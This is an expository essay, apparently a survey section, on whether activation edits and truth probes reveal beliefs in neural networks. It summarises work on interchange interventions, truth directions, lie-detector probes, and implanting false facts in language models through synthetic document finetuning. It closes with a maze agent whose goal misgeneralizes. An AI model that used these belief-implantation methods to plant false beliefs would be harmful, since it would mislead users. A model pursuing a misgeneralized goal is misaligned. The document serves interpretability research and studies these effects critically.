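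Sutter and colleagues' main example is a matching task. The input is two pairs of items, and the answer is yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm computes L, which is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if not, and R, which does the same for the second pair. It answers yes if L and R are equal. For the input A A B C, L is 1 and R is 0, so the answer is no. For D E F F, L is 0 and R is 1, so the answer is also no. Replacing the first input's L with the second's makes both variables 0, so the algorithm answers yes. A network that uses L and R should also answer yes when a researcher copies the activations that hold L from its run on the second input into its run on the first, although it would answer no to either input alone.

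Those activations needn't be separate units. Imagine a network with two units, h₁ = L + R and h₂ = L − R, which answers yes if h₂ is 0. The first input gives (1, 1) and the second gives (1, −1). Copying either unit from the second run into the first still produces a no. The researcher can get round this by rewriting the activations in new coordinates:

φ(h) = ((h₁ + h₂)/2, (h₁ − h₂)/2) = (L, R)

The two inputs become (1, 0) and (0, 1). Replacing the first coordinate of the first input gives (0, 0), which converts back to h = (0, 0), and the network answers yes. Sutter and colleagues call φ an alignment map, and it has to be reversible so that the researcher can turn the edited coordinates back into activations.

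The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (1/n) Σ [N(bᵢ, sᵢ) = A(bᵢ, sᵢ)]

Here N(b, s) is the network's answer to input b after the researcher has copied in the coordinate for L from input s. A(b, s) is the algorithm's answer to b when L takes its value from s. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't, and n is the number of pairs. If all combinations of L and R are equally common, φ scores 1 on the toy network, while copying h₁ or h₂ directly scores 0.5, which is chance level.

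In a real network, nobody knows φ in advance. The standard method, distributed alignment search, trains φ so that the edited network gives the algorithm's answers as often as possible, then measures IIA on new pairs.

### How the map can do the work

Most researchers allow only linear maps, which, like the one above, just multiply by constants and add. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that without the restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five conditions:

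- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, as one can with strings of text.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell each input from every other.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would make the network give it.
- The network is large enough to have a place for each of the algorithm's variables, with something to spare in each layer.
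- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs a suitable map. In the matching task, the coordinate for L identifies the whole input, such as A A B C, rather than just whether the first pair matches, and so do the remaining coordinates. This is possible because the inputs are countable, so each can have its own real number. After a swap, the coordinate for L identifies the source input and the others identify the base input, which together determine the algorithm's answer. This mixed state never arises in an ordinary run, so the map can convert it back into any unused activations. The proof chooses activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer.

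The map then supplies the answers. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to give each answer, and it may never have computed L or R. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, and its last condition excludes networks that can't do the task. The case against the test based on untrained networks therefore depends on experiments.

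### Perfect scores from random weights

For the matching task, the researchers trained a small network with three layers of 16 units, which learned to answer almost perfectly. With linear maps, the score for the algorithm with L and R dropped substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network held the two variables. With non-linear maps, however, the score was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex map also reached over 80 per cent on a network with random weights in the best of five attempts, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. However, an algorithm that merely stores the first item scored around 50 per cent with every kind of map, probably because the non-linear ones were still too small.

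The results were more striking for the open Pythia language models, which Sutter and colleagues tested in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a typical sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Non-linear maps scored 100 per cent on models with random weights, at every size. The two smallest models don't learn the task even when fully trained.

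The largest model began to succeed at the task after about 3,000 steps of training, but the most complex map had near-perfect scores from the start. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

Bayes' rule shows why a test like this can become empty:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | mechanism) / P(pass | no mechanism)

A high score on an intervention test is evidence that a network has a mechanism only to the extent that a network without it would have scored lower. If the map is so flexible that any network would pass, with or without the mechanism, a pass doesn't change the odds that the mechanism is there. If only one in ten networks without the mechanism would pass, a pass can make those odds up to ten times higher.

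Restricting the map is one way to do this. In the language models, the linear map scored close to 100 per cent only after full training. But requiring a linear map means assuming that the network stores its information linearly, and some networks don't. Sutter and colleagues cite work in which language models represent the days of the week on a circle. They see no principled way to choose how complex a map may be. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may supply part of the solution.

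Another way is to make the test inputs more different from the training inputs. In the main experiments, the two sets shared names but no sentences. With separate names for each set, even the complex map failed on the random model. On the trained model it still scored 100 per cent, and the linear map did fairly well. This is the most useful result in the paper for anyone who wants to keep using such tests, because it separates the trained model from the random one without assuming anything about how either stores information. However, it comes from only one task and one model size.

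This objection applies less to the Othello-GPT edits because the researchers trained their probes to read the board, not to make edits succeed.

### An edit that wakes a dormant pathway

A map can mislead even when it is as simple as possible. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that copying activations along a single direction can have the predicted effect by way of a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that returns whatever number x it receives:

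h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The third unit carries x to the output. The first also holds x but is disconnected because its weight is zero. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but never varies.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 3 and copies in activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first two units. The activations change from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output is 2·1 + 3 = 5. Copying the third unit would have given the same output, but here the third unit still holds 3. The edit works because the first unit differs between the two runs, and the chosen direction turns part of that difference into a change in the second unit.

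Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, using sentences like the one about the mango. Other researchers had already traced how this model picks the right name, and one layer seemed to contribute almost nothing. Distributed alignment search nevertheless found a direction among that layer's hidden units that appeared to carry the order of the names. The table compares this direction with one in the shared channel to which each layer adds its output. The middle column gives the average percentage fall in the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log odds, so a fall of more than 100 per cent means the preference has reversed.

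| What the researchers copied | Fall in preference (%) | Answers switched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All the hidden units of the layer | −8 | 0.0 |
| The direction found in the layer | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| All of the shared channel | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| The direction found in the shared channel | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

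Copying the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer, while copying one direction within it greatly weakened that answer. Most of this effect vanished once the researchers removed the part of the direction that later layers can't read, as one would expect if the effect depended on that part. The direction in the shared channel kept nearly all of its effect. Many directions could produce such illusions, because later layers can't read at least three quarters of the dimensions among the layer's hidden units.

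It is suspicious when copying a direction has a larger effect than copying the whole state, but this doesn't prove that the direction isn't genuine. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the direction Makelov and colleagues consider genuine also has a larger effect than copying the whole state at the same place.

The illusion matters for editing what a model takes to be true. Other researchers had found that a common method of changing a stored fact works even on weights that don't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can create a new pathway instead of altering the old one. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may therefore still contain the mechanism it originally used to answer "Paris".

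According to Sutter and colleagues' summary, Wu and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that the illusions may result from particular ways of evaluating edits, and that they depend on the definition of causality. Makelov and colleagues had conceded something similar about the toy network. If one describes its hidden layer using different axes, the supposedly illusory direction carries x to the output, and the third unit becomes a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. There is no mathematical reason to prefer the original axes. Doing this in GPT-2 would require combining activations from separate components, so Makelov and colleagues think the distinction is real there.

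Anyone who only wants to control a model can perhaps ignore this dispute, since the edit works either way. But it matters for belief, because we mostly cite beliefs to explain what someone did when nobody was interfering. Makelov and colleagues seem right that a pathway that is inactive in every ordinary run can't explain an ordinary answer, though in a system with no natural division into components it may be impossible to say which pathway was inactive.

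### Deciding in advance what an edit changes

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, use a dialogue to raise a more general problem. Omar has measured two related quantities, A and B, and Sofia is sure that A causes B. She predicts that if he intervenes to set B to 5, A will not change. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A changes too. Sofia tells him that he must have intervened on A as well. He keeps trying until B is 5 and A is unchanged, and Sofia says she was right. But she would have rejected any attempt that turned out differently, so she would have reached the same conclusion if B caused A.

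Jørgensen and colleagues list four properties one might want in a rule for deciding which actions count as which interventions. They prove that any rule with all four is circular in the same way as Sofia's. Under a circular rule, no experiment can refute a causal model that fits the data collected without interventions.

A researcher who edits an agent's supposed belief about a prize can easily end up in Sofia's position. If the agent doesn't turn, the edit may have been too weak or changed something else as well, so the researcher tries other layers and edit sizes until it does. Distributed alignment search does much the same automatically, because training discards maps whose edits give the wrong answers. Researchers can avoid this by deciding beforehand which edits count and accepting the result if they fail. Jørgensen and colleagues think any such rule depends on assumptions, which laboratories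 often build into their protocols without stating them.

It also helps to state exactly what quantity an experiment measures, which statisticians call the estimand. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about networks into three levels. A probe score shows an association, and an edit shows the average effect of a change over some set of inputs. Third-level claims are counterfactual, meaning that the output on a particular input would have been different if a particular state had been different. "The agent turned left because it believed the prize was there" is a third-level claim. Even when researchers rerun a network on the same input, they have to specify what else stays fixed.

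On this account, a successful edit of the form h + αv shows only that v is a "control handle". To claim that the model represents a concept along v, researchers also need evidence that the same direction works on other kinds of input, affects little else, and combines properly with other edits. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that the wording of about half could suggest more than the evidence supported. They attributed this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

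More experiments of the same type may not help. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of that data can determine which of them a direction represents. Mazes in which the coin always lies beside the prize create the same problem.

In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) argues that because an intervention score is an average over a population of inputs and a population of edits, researchers should state both populations and give a confidence interval. If the measured IIA is 0.90 on 100 random pairs, the true value could be as low as 0.76 by a simple, conservative bound. Asiaee's intervals remain valid even if researchers check results as they come in or sample more of the cases where they expect a failure.

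### Controls for a claim of causal efficacy

Five controls deal with most of these problems, though each leaves something open:

- Untrained networks. Repeat the whole procedure, including any training of the map, on a copy of the network with random weights. A much lower score there makes it unlikely that the map produced the result by itself. The trained network might still score higher only because its activations give the map better material to work with.
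- Restricted maps. Choose the kind of map before seeing the results, and report how the score changes as the map becomes more complex. This limits how much of the task the map can solve. It doesn't prevent the subspace illusion, which needs only one direction, and it may miss information that the network stores non-linearly.
- Held-out inputs. Test the edit on names, objects and sentence patterns that played no part in finding it. This catches a map that has memorised an answer key. A shortcut that works equally well in both sets will survive, as will any confusion between two things that change together in both.
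- Edits within the normal activation range. Check each direction that later layers can read, and not just the overall size of the edit. As *Whose Effect Is It?* observes, an edit can wake a dormant pathway without being unusually large. In the toy network above, it is half as long as the full difference between the two runs, but it gives the second unit a value that no input produces. Even if every direction stays within its normal range, the combination may be one that never occurs.
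- Specific effects. The edit should change the answers that depend on the supposed content and leave others alone. This counts against a general disturbance and gives some support to Dretske's requirement that a state have its effects because of what it represents. Nobody can check every other answer.

A state that passed all five would very probably be a real cause of the network's behaviour, but it might still not be a belief. The direction in GPT-2's shared channel is a good candidate for a real cause, since Makelov and colleagues confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism. Later parts of the network use it to determine which of two names to pass over. One could describe its content as "the repeated name came first", which a system might believe, or as "ignore the first name", which is an instruction. Both descriptions predict the same result for every edit in the table.

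## Directions in activation space that track truth

The direction in GPT-2's shared channel concerns only the order of two names. A representation of truth would be far more general, since a statement on any subject can be true or false. Researchers who found one could use it to read what a model takes to be true about cities, medicines or a job applicant. Several groups have looked for one in language models, and this is the case in which researchers have measured all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards.

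### Probes that fail on "not"

According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Azaria and Mitchell (2023) gave true and false statements on six topics to two models of about 7 billion parameters, OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B. They recorded the activations at five layers, from the middle of the network to the end, and used these labelled examples to train a probe with three hidden layers to predict whether each statement was true. The probe learned from five topics and then classified statements on the sixth with high accuracy, so it couldn't have succeeded just by learning about one subject.

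A probe like this needs labels, which researchers don't have for the questions they most want to ask. Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, pairs each question with both of its answers, such as "Is Paris in France? Yes" and "Is Paris in France? No". A probe turns the activations for the two versions into probabilities of being true, p⁺ for yes and p⁻ for no. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

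loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its negation. A probe could achieve that by returning 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. Two values of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, whereas 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01. Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 gives the same loss, so the loss can't show which end of the direction is truth.

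Azaria and Mitchell selected their probes for accuracy, and Burns and colleagues selected theirs for one small part of coherence. Levinstein and Herrmann tested both methods on LLaMA 30B in *Still no lie detector for language models* (2023) and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's probes, for example, failed on statements containing the word "not". *Truth is Universal* (2024) points out that Azaria and Mitchell had trained their classifier only on affirmative statements.

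*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) makes a suggestion that helps explain why a probe can do well on one kind of sentence and badly on another. Suppose a model's activations have just two entries, one for truth and one for how closely the things mentioned are associated, as Beijing is with China. "Beijing is in China" gives (1, 1) and "Beijing is in Poland" gives (−1, −1). Adding "not" reverses the truth of each sentence but leaves the association unchanged, so "Beijing is not in Poland" gives (1, −1) and "Beijing is not in China" gives (−1, 1). A probe trained only on the affirmative sentences could learn the weights (1, 1), which give those sentences scores of 2 and −2. It would give both negated sentences a score of 0, so it couldn't tell which was true. If the training data also included negated sentences, only the first entry would reliably track truth, and the probe should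 learn (1, 0).

Another problem with the unsupervised method is that many things besides truth satisfy its loss. In an experiment reported in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), the method normally learned to separate positive reviews from negative ones. When the researchers inserted the opinion of someone called Alice into the prompts, the method picked out her opinion instead. A probe that gives 1 to the answer Alice would choose and 0 to the other has a loss of zero, however wrong she is. The researchers expect more sophisticated methods based on consistency to have similar problems.

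### Flipping "true" and "false"

Marks and Tegmark investigated whether language models represent truth in a general way, and whether they use that representation. They wrote sets of statements that models can almost certainly classify correctly as true or false, with a fixed template for each set. The sets covered the locations of cities ("The city of Paris is in France"), translations of Spanish words, and comparisons of numbers. They also negated statements and joined them with "and" or "or". They used the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of LLaMA-2.

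Marks and Tegmark first looked for where a model might store the truth of a statement. They gave the model two labelled examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced its activations, one token and one layer at a time, with those from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and measured how far each replacement moved the answer from FALSE towards TRUE. Activations mattered in three places: at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where they already encoded the word the model was about to produce. Marks and Tegmark studied the activations at the end of the statement, where a model could store whether the whole sentence was true before it had to answer.

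To find a direction there, they simply subtracted one average from another:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average of h over true statements and μ₋ is its average over false ones. If one first subtracts the overall average from every h, sigmoid(θ·h) is what Marks and Tegmark call a mass-mean probe.

An ordinary linear probe is trained to classify the training data as well as possible, but the direction it learns can be the wrong one for editing activations. Suppose truth lies along (1, 0) and sentence length, an unrelated feature, lies along (1, 1). Sentence length adds noise to the first entry, so a good classifier will learn something close to (1, −1), which cancels the noise because (1, 1)·(1, −1) = 0. But adding (1, −1) to the activations is the same as adding (2, 0) and subtracting (1, 1), so the edit changes sentence length along with truth. Using the difference between the average activations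 for true and false statements avoids this problem if sentence length varies equally in both groups, because its effect then cancels in the subtraction.

For the edits, the model read two labelled translations and then a third, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", which it had to label. Marks and Tegmark added θ at the end of false statements and subtracted it at the end of true ones. They scaled θ so that, by the probe's reading, this would turn the average false statement into the average true one. Their score for making false statements look true is:

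effect = (D′ − D₋) / (D₊ − D₋)

The effect of the edit is the fraction of the gap between false and true statements that it closes, measured by the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). Suppose this average is 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, and the edit raises the average for false ones to 0.4. The effect is then 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. An effect of 1 means that, on average, the model labels the false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels the true ones. The effect of the opposite edit is calculated in the same way.

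| Statements that supplied the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Ordinary linear probe | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | Ordinary linear probe | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with negations | Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
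| Cities, with negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "x is larger than y" | Difference of averages | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

None of these directions came from sentences about Spanish, so an edit that works here passes a demanding version of the held-out test. A direction derived from statements about the locations of cities or the sizes of numbers could change the model's output about the meaning of "fruta". The different kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the 13-billion-parameter model, edits along their directions had very different effects. A probe's accuracy is therefore again a poor guide to the effect of editing along its direction.

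The direction in the last row comes from text that states no facts, in which the final token is either the model's most likely continuation or its hundredth most likely. This direction should track how probable text is, yet it still had much of a truth direction's effect in making false statements look true. On the Spanish statements, truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95, so the experiment can hardly separate them. The negated Spanish statements would make a better test, because there the correlation is −0.89. For example, the most natural continuation of "The Spanish word 'fruta' does not mean" is "fruit", which makes the statement false. An edit that raises truth and an edit that raises probability should therefore push the labels for those statements in opposite directions.

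Some evidence suggests that the models represent more than probability. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where probable statements tend to be false. In the largest model, the probability direction was also much less effective than the truth directions at making true statements look false. But Marks and Tegmark admit that tests using uncontroversial statements can't distinguish truth from being commonly believed or easy to verify.

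### One direction or several

Whether a single direction separates all true statements from false ones seems to depend on the model and the layer. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separate along opposite directions, so a probe trained on one set would tend to get the other backwards. In the 70-billion-parameter version, they share a direction. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions for statements about cities and for their negations are opposed in the early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned. This divergence between affirmative and negated statements looks more like a stage on the way to a general representation, which larger models and later layers reach, than a problem for uniformity, as Herrmann and Levinstein took it to be. In both models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified over 95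 per cent of statements about Spanish translations.

Later papers disagree about how widely truth directions generalize. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cites some studies in which they carry over to other subjects and even to strategic deception, and others that find "multiple, distinct notions of truth". *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests probes on reworded statements and concludes that the representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a probe trained on both affirmative and negated facts, which should have fixed the problem with negation, can perform poorly when the statement is part of a chat.

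The problem with chats may be more serious than the one with "not". In the training data the model only reads statements, but in a chat it may make the statement itself, perhaps because a user asked for a story or an advertisement. If a state tracks the truth of "Penguins can fly" when the sentence stands alone but not when the model writes it in an answer, it is little help in finding out whether the model believes what it is saying. The researchers responded by training a new version of the probe on chats. If that version works, the information can be read from the model's activations during chats, though perhaps not in the same form.

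### Measuring all four standards

Mendozza and Søgaard applied Herrmann and Levinstein's proposal by training linear probes, with controls, on the shared channel of ordinary language models and on single attention heads. Transformers split each layer's attention step among several heads, each of which separately brings in information from other tokens. The large models did well on accuracy, since their activations were strongly sensitive to truth. Steering the activations along a probe's direction reliably changed what a model did, which Mendozza and Søgaard count as use. Coherence was moderate across the models. For uniformity, probes trained on diverse data gave truth directions consistent across domains.

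The result for uniformity fits the toy example about Beijing, in which more varied training data makes the probe less likely to track mere association. But diverse training can also hide a lack of uniformity. A model could encode the truth of statements about cities in one entry of its activations and the truth of statements about numbers in another, so that a true statement gives (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on the subject. A probe trained on both subjects can learn the weights (1, 1) and classify both perfectly, even though the model uses two separate codes. Editing the activations along (1, 1) would even change the model's answers on both subjects. Ruling this out requires testing the probe on a subject left out of its training data, as Azaria and Mitchell did, or showing that a direction found from cities alone works on numbers. Marks and Tegmark's edits take the second approach, so they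 are better evidence for a shared code than any probe trained on a mixture.

Moderate coherence is the weakest of the four results, and how much it matters is open to dispute. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) holds that a probe with incoherent outputs has failed to reveal a belief, while Herrmann and Levinstein treat coherence as a matter of degree. An average score can also hide a systematic fault. Mendozza and Søgaard measured coherence partly with calibrated probes. A probe is calibrated if, for example, nine in ten of the statements it rates at 0.9 are true. Suppose a probe is calibrated on affirmative statements, rating each at 0.9 or 0.1, but can't classify negated ones and gives them all 0.5. If half of the negated statements are true, this probe is perfectly calibrated, yet its probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 1.4 or 0.6 instead of 1. A researcher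 would want to know whether incoherence in the real models is scattered at random, as human carelessness might be, or concentrated on particular words.

Mendozza and Søgaard found the results for single heads especially encouraging. A belief stored in a few small components would be easier to find and monitor than one spread over the whole network. However, *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) gives a reason for caution. It examined heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on five kinds of simple computation. Researchers often assign a role to a head because removing it damages a behaviour, its activations encode the relevant information and restoring them repairs the damage. Quirke tested whether the same activations would also carry the computation into a different prompt. In the roughly eight combinations of model and task that received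 the full test, they didn't transfer it cleanly. Quirke didn't test how heads represent truth, so these results don't contradict Mendozza and Søgaard. But they are a reason to want evidence that activations marking a statement as true or false in one prompt have the same effect in another.

### Does steering show a belief at work?

Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have attitudes such as belief according to some standard accounts, including minimal functionalism. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of what tends to cause it and what it causes in combination with other states. Minimal functionalism requires only a few of these connections. The results show two of them, since true statements tend to produce the state and changing the state changes what the model does.

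If two connections like these are enough for belief, Mendozza and Søgaard are right. But the states that register binocular disparity have them too, so a functionalism this minimal could not distinguish beliefs from subdoxastic states. A version that also requires inferential integration, or effects that depend on the system's goals, could distinguish them, but then a reliable change in behaviour under steering would not be enough to show that a representation is a belief.

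In every prompt of Marks and Tegmark's labelling task, the right label for a true statement was TRUE. The direction might therefore represent the truth of the statement or the answer the model should give. Swapping the labels would distinguish these possibilities. An experimenter could tell the model to write FALSE after true statements and TRUE after false ones, then shift its activations for a true statement towards falsity. If the direction represents truth, the answer should change from FALSE to TRUE. If it only promotes the word FALSE, the model should give FALSE an even higher probability. A clear result from this small change to the experiment would remove the most obvious rival explanation.

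Passing that test would show that the state can serve more than one instruction about labels, but labelling is still a kind of report. A question like the one about the phrasebook would test more than labelling. The experimenter could edit the model's representation of the sentence about Chicago towards truth, then ask which currency a traveller should take. Answering Canadian dollars would not be enough to show belief, because someone who was only supposing that Chicago was in Canada would give the same advice. The experimenter would also have to find out what the model did when told to stop supposing.

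If a model ordinarily uses the state that a probe reads, the probe and the model's own answers should mostly agree. They sometimes disagree, and probes have tended to be more accurate than answers, which led some researchers to say that models lie. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined these disagreements in *Cognitive Dissonance*. In many cases, the probe was better calibrated on uncertain answers but didn't have a larger share of correct, confident ones. In other cases, the probe and the model's answers did better on different questions, and combining them was more accurate than using either alone.

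Those last cases make it hard to identify the probe's reading with the model's belief. If the answers are sometimes right where the probe is wrong, the model must have information about the truth that the probe doesn't detect. The decoded state would then be one of several influences on the answer. It could still be part of a belief, but an interpreter who read only that part would sometimes be wrong about what the model believes. Friedman and Duede argue more generally that methods of this kind are too fragile to settle what a model believes and that interpretability research should start from behaviour.

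### Planting a false fact

Researchers can get more behaviour to examine by giving a model a belief it didn't have and seeing how far the effects extend. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others contradicted the record of recent events, or were plausible technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane. The most egregious, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge. Each claim had several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true.

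The researchers compared three ways of implanting the claims, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The first was prompting. Another model wrote 20 instructions designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one. The second was AlphaEdit, which alters selected weights to replace one stored association with another, such as changing the recommended temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F. The third was synthetic document finetuning. A language model wrote 40,000 documents that presupposed the claim, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers then continued training the target model on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, the model tended to bring up the claim unprompted.

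To test whether a false claim affected a model's responses on related topics, the researchers set tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. A model that treats 450°F as the right temperature for baking cakes should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven. It should also change its advice on safety in commercial bakeries and, less directly, its estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, because hotter ovens wear out sooner. A second language model classified each response as consistent with the false claim or the truth, and the researchers excluded ambiguous responses.

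Prompting and training on documents both produced claims that spread in this way, though the most egregious ones had less effect on practical tasks. AlphaEdit did not produce such claims, and often implanted one aspect of a claim without the rest. This is roughly what one would expect if an edit can create a new pathway to an answer while leaving the old mechanism in place. The results for events after the training data ended are less informative, because the unedited model already treated many of the false versions as plausible.

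This is much better evidence of use than a changed label. The documents contained no instructions for programming an oven, so the model had to apply the temperature to a new task. It also had to combine the temperature with further beliefs about machinery to estimate maintenance. Claims implanted with documents do well on Stich's test for inferential integration. However, training on 80,000 documents alters weights throughout the model, and nobody has shown which internal state produces the estimates. Marks and Tegmark knew exactly what they had edited, but the only effect they saw was a changed label.

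### Supposing and believing under pressure

The tests so far don't distinguish a model that believes the claim from one that is playing along, and a model might well take a prompt that describes a false world as an invitation to play along. Slocum and colleagues therefore challenged the models. In one test they told the model that someone had just trained it on something false, and told it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another they asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns, pointing out contradictions.

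The prompted models and those edited with AlphaEdit often abandoned the claims. Most of the claims implanted with documents survived, except for some of the egregious ones, and the models often defended them with details from the invented world. The researchers also trained Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason at length before answering, on six of the claims. It held them about as firmly after 1,200 tokens of reasoning as after none. In one case its reasoning mentioned that the usual advice for cakes is 350°F, but it still chose 450°F.

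The instruction to use common sense is the most useful of these challenges because it contains no information about ovens. A model that really believed that cakes bake at 450°F would have no particular reason to change its answer. If the answer reverts to 350°F, the model most likely had the correct figure available all along and was setting it aside because of the prompt, as people set aside what they know when they suppose something.

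Resistance to argument is harder to interpret. Beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence, and the researchers say the second model offered convincing arguments and explicit contradictions. A model that never changed its position might be dogmatic, or it might have learned from 40,000 documents to defend one claim whenever someone challenges it. A model that really knows something should still change its position when given a good argument, but not a bad one, so a fairer test would vary the quality of the arguments and compare the implanted claim with a true one that the model learned in the ordinary way.

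Some claims held up in one setting but not in another. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. One could call this a fragmented belief, but the model would also behave this way if training had taught it a method for physics problems without changing its view of gravity.

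A later paper, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), tries to combine the convenience of a prompt with the depth of training. The researchers trained a model on a few hundred documents for each fact, with the fact stated in the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation), so that the model would learn to treat whatever appears there as true. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the model still abandoned the facts when someone challenged them over several turns. Facts taught through ordinary document training were more robust.

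### What truth probes read in an edited model

Slocum and colleagues also trained truth probes on general knowledge and applied them to the implanted claims. They counted an implantation as successful only if the probe classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. Both prompting and document training usually met this standard, except with the most egregious claims.

Training a model on documents that present a false claim as true helps distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks what the model takes to be true. Marks and Tegmark couldn't separate the two because they nearly always coincide for ordinary facts. If a probe classifies "cakes bake at 450°F" as true after this training, its output matches what the model takes to be true rather than what is true. The probe might still be tracking what is commonly believed, since the documents describe a world in which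 everybody bakes at 450°F.

The probes classified claims introduced by prompting as true, but the models often dropped those claims when challenged. So a truth probe can return "true" for something the model is only supposing. Such a probe would still meet the accuracy standard on ordinary facts, and edits along its direction might change the model's answers, even though the probe can't distinguish belief from supposition.

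A stricter test did show a difference. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects with nothing implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects to separate true statements from false ones, labelling the implanted falsehoods false, and tested it on the remaining subject. They included implanted true facts so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising material from synthetic documents. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but failed on the most plausible ones implanted with documents, including all the claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. For those claims, the method found no single direction that separated the implanted falsehoods from what the model had learned in the ordinary way.

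Slocum and colleagues rightly say that a difference the probes can detect isn't proof that the model disbelieves the claim. Where the probes succeeded, the model may have represented the claim as false at some level, or the probes may have detected something else. When the researchers broke one probe down into more interpretable features, they found that it gave weight to whether a statement was hypothetical and to how normal it sounded. The weight on hypotheticals fits the idea that the model was only supposing the claim. The weight on normality may just reflect the synthetic documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

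The oven code also doesn't settle whether the model believes 450°F is the right temperature or has only been trained to aim at recommending it, as an advertiser might promote a product without having a view of its merits. The maintenance estimates count against the second explanation. If the model believes that bakeries bake at 450°F, it has a reason to think they already spend more on their ovens. Merely wanting people to bake at that temperature would not give it that reason.

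## The maze-solving agent: belief about the cheese or goal of reaching it

The bakery estimates were useful because a language model can answer questions that have little to do with any goal it might have. A network that only steers through mazes can't answer questions, so its moves are the only behavioural evidence of both its goals and where it takes things to be. This makes it much harder to tell which of the two an edit has changed. The best-known case is a simulated mouse that learned to find cheese.

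### Cheese in the corner

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the mouse by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights to make actions that lead to reward more likely. At each step the network receives a picture of the maze from above and chooses a move. The mouse earned a reward for reaching the cheese, which was always in the top right corner of the 100,000 training mazes. When the researchers moved the cheese to random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. It could still find its way through unfamiliar mazes, so only its destination was wrong.

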